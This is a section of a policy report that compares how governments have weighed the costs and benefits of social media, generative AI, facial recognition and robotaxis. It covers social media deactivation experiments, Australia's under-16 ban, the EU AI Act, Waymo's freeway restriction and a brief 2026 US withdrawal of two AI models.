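The 2020 experiments measured the effects of giving up Facebook or Instagram rather than all social media. Phone records show that people who gave up Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, and people who gave up Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. Fewer than one in 100 of the people Meta invited took part. Meta owns both platforms and its staff worked on the study, although the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

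### A price and a mood

People asked for $180 on average to give up Facebook for four weeks, which comes to $31 billion across its 172 million American users. Yet about 80% of those who left in 2018 said that leaving had been good for them. Allcott and colleagues could not decide whether to trust the price or people's reports of how they felt.

One way to compare them is to put a price on mood. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance values one extra point of life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, at £13,000 if it lasts a year. If a standard deviation on that scale is 1.8 points, which is typical, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations for four weeks is worth about £160, or roughly $200, a little more than the $180 that users asked for. At 0.06 it is worth about $140, a little less. The calculation is crude because the experiments also measured mood in other ways, but it shows that a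 barely noticeable effect on mood can be as large as the whole benefit.

Subtracting one figure from the other is right only if users ignore their mood when they name a price. If they know that Facebook makes them slightly miserable, the $180 already accounts for it. In the experiment, people who had spent four weeks away lowered their price for another four weeks by up to 14%, so they had misjudged something, though not by much. Habit may also inflate the price. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) reports an estimate by Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song that digital addiction drives about a third of social media use.

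### The price of leaving alone

A person who leaves Facebook alone gives up something that everybody else still has. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked whether the price would change if everyone left together. They put three questions to more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok or Instagram:

- What would you need to be paid to leave for four weeks while everyone else stays?
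- What would you need if the other students taking part had also been asked to leave?
- Would you pay, or need to be paid, to have all of them leave, including you?

Active users wanted an average of $55 to quit TikTok on their own and $47 to quit Instagram. When they expected others to quit too, they wanted $39 and $37. But they were willing to pay $24 to have everyone quit TikTok together, and $6 for Instagram.

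By these answers, using TikTok with everyone else is $24 worse than a campus without it and $55 better than being off it alone, which implies that being off it alone is $79 worse than a campus without it.

| The average user's position, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including this student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except this student | −$79 | −$53 |

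Each student is better off joining, but on average students would be better off if the app disappeared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the ozone problem for the United States. It also undermines the usual measure of benefit. The $31 billion figure for Facebook comes from asking people how much money they would need to leave on their own, so part of it may reflect the harm of being left out, which exists only because Facebook does.

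The researchers addressed two objections. Students might have disliked technology companies in general, so the researchers asked the same questions about phone maps, and students wanted money to lose those even if everybody lost them. Students might also have doubted that a mass departure would happen. The researchers had promised to carry it out if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and the Instagram group put the chance of it happening at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it.

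Only about half of the people who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may like the apps more. The answers to two questions also conflict. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46% would pay and 57% preferred a world without it. The size of the trap is therefore uncertain, and nobody knows whether it exists for older people, who may have more to lose from Facebook groups than students have from TikTok. There is much stronger evidence that many users would gain if everyone left.

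### Two readings of teenagers' mental health

A heated argument about social media concerns adolescents too young for any of these experiments. Rates of depression and anxiety among American teenagers rose steeply in the 2010s, as smartphones spread. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media were a major cause. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that the research does not support this, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may spend more time online.

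Experiments with young adults favour Haidt's side. *Social Media and Adolescent Mental Health*, a literature review, cites a trial in which students who cut their use to about 30 minutes a day for three weeks became less lonely and depressed. In the 2020 Instagram experiment, the gain for women aged 18 to 24 was 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice that of any other group. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but it fits what Haidt's supporters had predicted.

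Odgers's side can point to how small the measured effects are. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, an Australian study, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note that even reviews of earlier reviews have found only small associations between social media and teenagers' mental health. They add that many teenagers consider social media vital to their friendships. Most of the evidence on mental health is correlational, and Allcott and colleagues found that the usual ways of analysing correlations gave answers that differed unpredictably from the results of their own experiment.

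In a study in the English city of Bradford, pupils aged 12 to 15 reported spending nearly three and a half hours a day on social media. Pickavance (2026), in *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, calculates that a three-hour limit could prevent as many as 13 cases of serious anxiety and depression symptoms per school if social media causes them, but none if it doesn't.

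A diffuse harm can be small for each person but large in total. Suppose that 15% of teenagers would be seriously depressed without social media, that symptoms follow a bell curve, and that social media worsens everyone's symptoms by 0.06 standard deviations, the effect that the 2020 experiment found for Facebook users. Then 16.4% would be seriously depressed. Few parents would notice the change in their own child, but among 20 million teenagers it would mean nearly 290,000 more cases.

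The two sides also disagree about what an experiment on individuals can reveal. A teenager who gives up Instagram for a month while the rest of the class stays on it may lose touch with friends and feel no better, even if the whole class would be happier without it. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the plan for a new trial, makes this point and assigns whole groups of friends to cut down together. It also reports that relatively few earlier trials included anyone under 18.

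Odgers's side has the stronger case on what researchers have measured so far, but Haidt's side has a good argument that they have been measuring the wrong thing. Age limits such as Australia's, which since December 2025 has required social media platforms to keep out children under 16, apply to whole school classes at once, so studying their effects may settle more than another trial on individuals could.

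### What is generative AI worth?

Researchers estimate generative AI's benefit to its users with the same question the Facebook studies used. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that American users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. For 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, more than ten times what the main developers earned from it in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index put the value at $172 billion by early 2026.

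Those figures have the same flaw as the $31 billion for Facebook. A student may want a large payment to write essays without AI while the rest of the class uses it, and still prefer that nobody had it. How much of the $172 billion reflects this problem depends on what people use AI for. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a medical letter benefits whether or not other people use one.

Studies of AI at work have found effects of very different sizes. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues followed more than 5,000 customer-service agents at one company and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, with most of the gain going to beginners. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records up to 2024. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no effect on pay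 or hours and could rule out one larger than 1%. Both results come from earlier AI systems, and the technology has improved a great deal since then.

Measuring the gain is also getting harder as people come to depend on the tools. In early 2025 the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers real tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. When METR repeated the study, the results pointed towards a gain, but many programmers would no longer do some tasks without AI, so there was less unaided work to compare against.

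Some harms have also been measured, though few in money. In American payroll records, Brynjolfsson and other colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Other economists blame higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom. Even if AI is the cause, a cost-benefit analysis would count only part of the lost wages as a loss, because customers and employers gain some of the money.

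Researchers at Caltech and the University of California, Riverside, estimated in 2024 that air pollution from powering American data centres could cause more than $20 billion a year in health damage by about 2030. That figure covers all data centres, not just those used for AI. Of the harms discussed here, this is the only one that EPA's older methods could price directly, because it comes largely from fine particles.

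Other harms have been counted, but without a baseline for comparison. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users, that is over a million people a week. The figure does not show how many of them the chatbot made worse, how many it helped, or how many would have felt the same without it.

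Several large effects have no credible estimate, including the loss of trust in genuine photographs and recordings, the decay of skills that people stop practising, and the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Some benefits have no credible estimate either, such as medicines that researchers would not have found without AI. A total that left out all of these effects would look precise but could easily show a net benefit where there is a net harm, or the reverse.

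### Weighing without a price

A regulator can still compare options by listing each effect in its own units. This works best when one option is better on every count, because then nobody needs to put a price on the effects. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a good example in 2025, a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Some pupils practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their textbooks. All then sat an exam without AI.

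| Help during practice | Practice marks | Exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook only | Baseline | Baseline |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The hint-giving version beats the ordinary chatbot on both measures, so a school can choose between them without deciding what an exam mark is worth. Most choices, such as the one between dollars and tons in EPA's gas-turbine rule, are harder.

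Ranges help when analysts can price an effect but disagree about the amount. If both ends of the range lead to the same decision, the disagreement doesn't matter. Waymo's cars come out well ahead whether they reduce crashes by 68%, as IIHS estimates, or by 82%, as Waymo does. Estimates of TikTok's value to a student run from a gain of $55 to a loss of $24, and better data wouldn't close that gap because the two figures measure different things. The gain is the right figure for a student deciding whether to quit, and the loss is the right one for a university deciding whether to discourage everyone from using it.

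When nobody can put a monetary value on the harm, analysts can still use break-even analysis, in which they calculate how large the harm would have to be to cancel the benefit. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis, recommends this for effects that agencies can't value.

For example, suppose an age limit keeps 1,000 teenagers off a social media platform for a year, and each would have wanted $50 every four weeks to stay off it, about what the college students asked for. The rule costs them $650,000 in total. The table uses the same bell curve as before to show how much preventing one case of serious depression must be worth for the rule to break even.

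| Effect of social media on symptoms (standard deviations) | Cases prevented per 1,000 teenagers | Break-even value of one case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | $283,000 |
| 0.03 | 7.1 | $92,000 |
| 0.06 | 14.4 | $45,000 |
| 0.12 | 29.7 | $22,000 |

Someone who believes the effect is 0.06 need only decide whether sparing a teenager a year of serious depression is worth more than $45,000, and many parents would immediately say yes. At 0.01 they might hesitate. The result also depends heavily on the collective trap. If teenagers are like the college students, they lose nothing by leaving together, so any effect above zero justifies the rule, apart from the expense of checking ages and the loss to those whose closest friends are online.

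The same method applies to a rare disaster, where the unknown is a probability. Generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to Americans. At $12 million a life, a disaster that killed 100,000 of them would be a loss of $1.2 trillion. Banning the technology would break even only if the chance of such a disaster were about 14% a year. A safeguard that removed the danger and cost 1% of the benefit would break even at about one chance in 700 a year.

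These figures leave out AI's value to businesses, and including it would raise both thresholds. They also use a value of life that comes from small everyday risks, and many people would pay far more to prevent deaths in one catastrophe than to prevent the same number of scattered deaths. Two officials who put the probability of catastrophe at one in 100 and one in 500 would agree to reject the ban and require the safeguard, even though break-even analysis can't reveal the true probability. If the safeguard removed only half the danger, it would break even at about one in 350, and they would have to settle their disagreement about the probability.

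## How have governments weighed computing technologies so far?

The British government used break-even analysis for its Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023. The Act requires social media companies and search engines to look for illegal content and keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. In its impact assessment, the government estimated the cost at about £2.5 billion over ten years, most of it for finding and removing content. It could not predict how much harm the law would prevent, so it took harms whose monetary cost researchers had already estimated, such as child sexual abuse and cyberstalking. It then calculated how much the law would have to reduce them for its benefits to equal its cost.

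With invented round numbers, if those harms cost £10 billion a year and the law costs £250 million a year, the law breaks even by reducing the harms by 2.5%. But a single threshold works only when just one quantity is unknown. Moderators who remove illegal posts also remove some lawful ones by mistake, and officials discussed the loss of free speech and privacy without putting a monetary value on it. If that loss were worth another £250 million a year, the law would have to reduce the harms by 5%.

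Many Britons also got round the law by using virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Proton, a VPN provider, reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% when pornography sites began checking ages in July 2025.

### Australia's scorecard

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. The government prepared this law in a hurry. It sought an exemption from a full impact analysis so that it could introduce the bill in 2024, in a letter published on the freedom-of-information website Right to Know. The responsible department eventually submitted reports from South Australia and Queensland, a summary of round tables and a 16-page supplement of its own. The Office of Impact Analysis accepted these papers as an "Impact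 Analysis Equivalent" (*Social Media Age Limit*, 2024). It checks such papers for relevance and coverage, but not quality.

The weighing is in the supplement, the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Impact Analysis Equivalent Supplementary Analysis* (2024). The department said platforms had released too little data for it to calculate costs and benefits, so it scored the effect on each group from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good).

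| Group | No age limit | Age limit |
|---|---|---|
| Children and teenagers | −3 | +2 |
| Their parents or guardians | −2 | +2 |
| Platforms | 0 | −2 |
| Users over the age limit | 0 | −2 |
| **Total** | **−5** | **0** |

The scores are judgements, and adding them up gives about 100 companies the same weight as all of the country's children. The result also depends on the law working. If teenagers and parents ended up no better off, their scores would stay at −3 and −2, and the age limit would total −9. The age limit scores better than doing nothing only if those two groups gain more than four of the nine points that the department expected.

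The scorecard didn't help the department choose a minimum age either, because the department gave the same scores to both its proposals, a minimum of 16 and a minimum of 14 with parental consent until 16. It preferred 16 because requiring consent would burden parents and force companies to check who a child's guardian was.

The department did estimate the cost of the age checks. It assumed that 20.8 million users would each need a check on four accounts at A$0.64 a check, or A$53 million in total. With staff time and later checks, the average is A$6.69 million a year over ten years. The assumption that only 22,500 people a year would sign up for new accounts looks badly wrong, since about 300,000 Australians turn 16 each year, but correcting it adds only about A$0.7 million a year. The estimate also leaves out users' time, which matters more. If each check took a minute and an hour were worth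 A$30, the first round would take A$42 million worth of users' time.

The department could have used these figures for a break-even analysis. If sparing a teenager a year of serious depression is worth A$50,000, the age limit would have to prevent about 134 cases a year among roughly a million Australians aged 13 to 15 to cover the cost of the checks. That is a low threshold, though it does not count whatever teenagers lose by leaving.

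The department expected that loss to be small, because it excluded messaging services and because teenagers would feel less pressure to be online if their friends weren't there either. The second reason matches the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among American students. The department also warned that children might move to fringe services with no moderators, or use VPNs and end up with adult accounts that lack protections for children. It included neither danger in the scores.

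### One year of the age limit

Most Australian teenagers under 16 stayed on social media after the country banned it for their age group. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a study that found 85% of those aged 12 to 15 still using it six months into the ban. *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a smaller survey from July 2026 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept one or opened a new one. They reported spending about as much time on social media each day as a different group had in February 2024. The sample is small and the two groups may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the 85% figure.

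The ban looks more successful when measured by closed accounts. Meta says it has removed more than 1.5 million accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia’s social media ban* (2026). But a teenager can have accounts on several platforms and open another after losing one. Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026) quotes a minister who credits tougher penalties with locking more teenagers out. If the minister is right, the July survey is already out of date.

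Partial compliance with the ban may be worse than none. Compared with a campus where nobody used TikTok, the American students were $24 worse off when everyone used it, and a student who was off it alone was $79 worse off. If Australian teenagers are similar, each would gain $24 if everyone left. If only 15% leave, the average loss rises from $24 to about $32, because those who obey lose touch with those who don't. These are rough figures from another country and an older age group, but they suggest that the early months may have harmed the children who obeyed the ban.

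The low compliance also means that Australia has not yet tested Haidt's claim that teenagers would be happier if whole classes left social media together. A finding that their mental health had not improved would be weak evidence against him while most of them are still using it.

### The price of the AI Act

Britain and Australia regulated online services. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in almost every field, so legislators sorted its uses by risk and banned a few outright. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems must test and document them and let people oversee them. These systems include software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or helps run a power grid. Companies must also tell users when they are talking to a chatbot. The act adds no new requirements for most other AI.

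The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options for regulating AI, ranging from a voluntary label to rules for every AI system. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated that a company supplying a typical high-risk system for €170,000 would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It also estimated that total compliance costs would be between €100 million and €500 million by 2025.

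Critics estimated a cost at least 60 times as large. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, said the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The 17% came from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in which consultants put the full cost of the requirements at about €29,000 for that €170,000 system.

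The research institute CEPS, which had worked on the study, replied that the critics had misread it by applying the cost to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, and by ignoring what companies already do routinely (CEPS, 2021). The first mistake alone accounts for most of the gap. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, which would reduce €30 billion to between €1.5 billion and €4.5 billion.

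The Commission's own figure was probably too low. It left out the cost of the quality management system that the Act requires, a set of procedures that can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such a system. That may be true of medical device makers, but a start-up whose only product sells for €170,000 could pay more for the procedures than it earns from its first sale. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (2021) also points out that the Commission left out some categories of cost that its consultants had counted.

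Officials expected the EU's AI Act to reduce danger to safety and rights and to increase trust in AI, but they could not put a monetary value on either benefit. A later study for the UK government criticised the European cost study for counting only the cost of compliance. It listed other effects that such a study should cover, including higher prices for customers, the burden on small firms and the loss of the AI systems that the Act prohibits.

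### Bans on grounds of rights

Since nobody estimated what the banned systems were worth, the bans cannot rest on a balance of costs and benefits. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- "social scoring", which means treating people badly because of unrelated past behaviour
- predicting that somebody will commit a crime purely from their personality or profile
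- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database
- reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

Legislators justified these bans by appealing to dignity, privacy, equality and the presumption of innocence. The bans work like a risk-only rule, since a company can't get an exemption for a social scoring system by showing that it is profitable. Supporters would say that rights are meant to work this way, because a government that could override a right whenever the benefits were large enough would not be respecting it. An economist would reply that the bans still give up some benefits, and that the public ought to know what they are.

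The bans are less absolute than either side suggests. Legislators doubted that software could read emotions reliably, so they had reason to think that banning it at work would give up few benefits. The police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing person or kidnapping victim, to prevent an imminent attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes, but not to find a pickpocket. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority, who must decide whether the search is necessary and proportionate. This process weighs benefits against harms without converting them into money, and it resembles the essential-use test.

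The European Parliament and the member states added half of the AI Act's bans and all of its rules for general-purpose AI during negotiations, so the 2021 assessment did not consider them. These additions followed public alarm about facial databases and then the success of ChatGPT. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. No official assessment compared that threshold with a higher or lower one.

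The high-risk rules, for which the Commission did estimate a cost, have moved more slowly than the bans. The main group was due to apply from August 2026. Because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that group until as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as lifts and toys until August 2028. It published a staff paper on the proposal instead of a full impact assessment.

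### City bans on facial recognition

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, without an impact assessment. The city's supervisors declared in the ordinance that the technology's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits", but they quantified neither. They had evidence that similar software made more mistakes with some groups. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women, but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

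San Francisco's ban on city use of facial recognition at first covered too much. City employees could not lawfully use phones that unlocked by scanning the owner's face, so in December 2019 the supervisors amended the ordinance to allow such phones. The ban also left a gap, because other police forces still had the software. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

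Other places reversed their bans. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, but in 2022, after a steep rise in murders, its council let detectives use it to investigate violent crimes. In 2021 Virginia barred its local police from using it without the legislature's approval, and a year later the state allowed listed uses if the software was at least 98% accurate in federal tests. Officials in both places changed their minds about the benefits without publishing an estimate of them.

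New Orleans required its police to report their facial recognition searches. In 2023, *Politico* reviewed roughly the first year of reports and found 15 completed searches, nearly all of them for Black suspects. Nine produced no match, three produced a wrong one, and the searches led to one arrest. Fifteen searches are too few to show whether the technology is worth having, but they are better evidence than San Francisco has, because its ban prevents it from collecting information about what it gives up.

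### Robotaxis off the freeway

California's regulators distinguished more clearly between uses of a technology. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driving without a human on freeways, but let it keep carrying passengers on city streets. Three of its cars had entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that in another incident a Waymo car appeared to try to get round highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

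The DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety", the same finding that Ruckelshaus declined to make about DDT when he let sales continue during the hearings. The DMV's main reason was that Waymo had already tried to fix the fault. After its cars drove into construction zones in May, Waymo stopped freeway trips, updated its software and resumed the trips in late July.

The DMV did not publish a comparison with human drivers, whose crashes in construction zones kill about 900 people a year in the United States. Waymo has a good safety record, but its published comparison covers only city streets, so it doesn't settle the matter. A human driver who misreads a barrier endangers one site, while a software fault can affect every car in a fleet, and three of them made this error together. Much of the danger falls on road workers, who don't benefit from the convenience.

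The officials also left out what passengers would do instead. Some will ride in a Waymo on city streets, which takes longer, and others will go by freeway with a human driver. Freeways have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets, so the detour may add a little risk. But the order is easy to reverse. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), Waymo can return to the freeway once it shows the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

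Waymo also paused freeway trips everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had offered them in five of its 13 areas. So Waymo gave up a minority of its service while it looked for the fault, and kept the city trips for which it has evidence of fewer injuries. Even without a cost-benefit analysis, it made roughly the choice that such an analysis would probably have supported.

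### Nineteen days without two AI models

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models without publishing any assessment of their benefits and harms. Anthropic, an American developer, had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive goods abroad, to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them. According to Fortune (2026), the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, which it could do at once because they ran on computers that it or its partners controlled.

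The government gave no details of its security concern. Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's understanding that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. LBC reported the company's objection that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If Anthropic was right about the reason, its objection resembles the Fifth Circuit's complaint about the asbestos ban. Nobody has built a model that is impossible to jailbreak, so a rule against any jailbreak would require zero risk.

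But jailbreaks range from making a model swear to helping somebody attack a hospital's computers. Officials may have found something much worse than usual, and they had good reason not to describe it publicly while the models were running, but less reason to stay silent afterwards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic restored the models the next day.

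A short withdrawal can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose the two models supplied a tenth of the $172 billion a year that generative AI is worth to American users. Losing them for 19 days would then cost about $900 million. The withdrawal would break even if it removed a one-in-1,300 chance, roughly, of a disaster costing $1.2 trillion. The true loss was probably smaller, since users could switch to Anthropic's older models or to its competitors. Outsiders still can't tell whether the danger was that large, or whether the order reduced it.

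The secrecy has continued since the order ended. In June President Trump also called for a "voluntary" framework under which developers would show the government their most advanced models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He points out that the framework is unpublished, so the public does not know which models it covers or whether developers may share them with other governments. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, makes the same argument. Conner works for that left-leaning think tank, so the two are not independent opinions, but anyone can check that the framework is unpublished.

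### Who had to prove what

| Case | Who had to show what | How the government divided uses | When it must reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | Platforms assess their own risks and act on them | By type and size of service | Two to five years after the main duties apply |
| Australia's age limit | Platforms must take reasonable steps | By age and type of service | After two years |
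| AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers must show compliance before sale | By purpose | Yearly review of the list |
| AI Act, bans | Nothing a supplier shows can lift a ban | By purpose | Yearly review of the list |
| San Francisco's ban | Nothing the police show can lift it | By who uses it | No date |
| California's freeway order | Waymo must show that it has fixed the fault | By type of road | When Waymo presents its evidence |
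| June 2026 withdrawal | Anthropic had to satisfy officials whose reasons were secret | By users' nationality | No date; lifted after 18 days |

Every government drew a line within the technology. Most chose a line that someone could check, which didn't always separate harmful uses from harmless ones. Type of road works well, because the fault appeared on freeways and an inspector can see where a car is. Age works fairly well, since younger teenagers seem to be more vulnerable, though platforms find it hard to verify. Nationality works poorly, because an American can misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreigner can, and Anthropic couldn't apply a nationality rule to its customers. The AI Act comes closest to dividing uses by harm, but a regulator may not know what a company uses its software for.

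In most of these cases companies bore the burden of proof, as the makers of DDT did once EPA's staff had shown a risk. This makes sense where the company holds the evidence. Waymo has the recordings from its cars, and platforms know far more than any ministry about what teenagers see. But a company can meet the burden only if it knows what it has to prove. The DMV told Waymo, in general terms, what evidence it wanted, while Anthropic, as far as the public can tell, had to guess what it needed to prove.

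None of the governments estimated the harm that substitutes would do, though the Australian department did list fringe services and VPNs among the risks. EPA made the same omission with asbestos, but it matters more for software than it did for asbestos pipe, because a teenager can switch to another app in a minute and a police officer can phone a neighbouring force and ask it to run a search.

A scheduled review is useful only if someone collects evidence beforehand. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is following several thousand children and their parents, which should give the reviewers better figures than a survey of 136 teenagers. San Francisco has set no date for reconsidering its ban and has no searches of its own to count.
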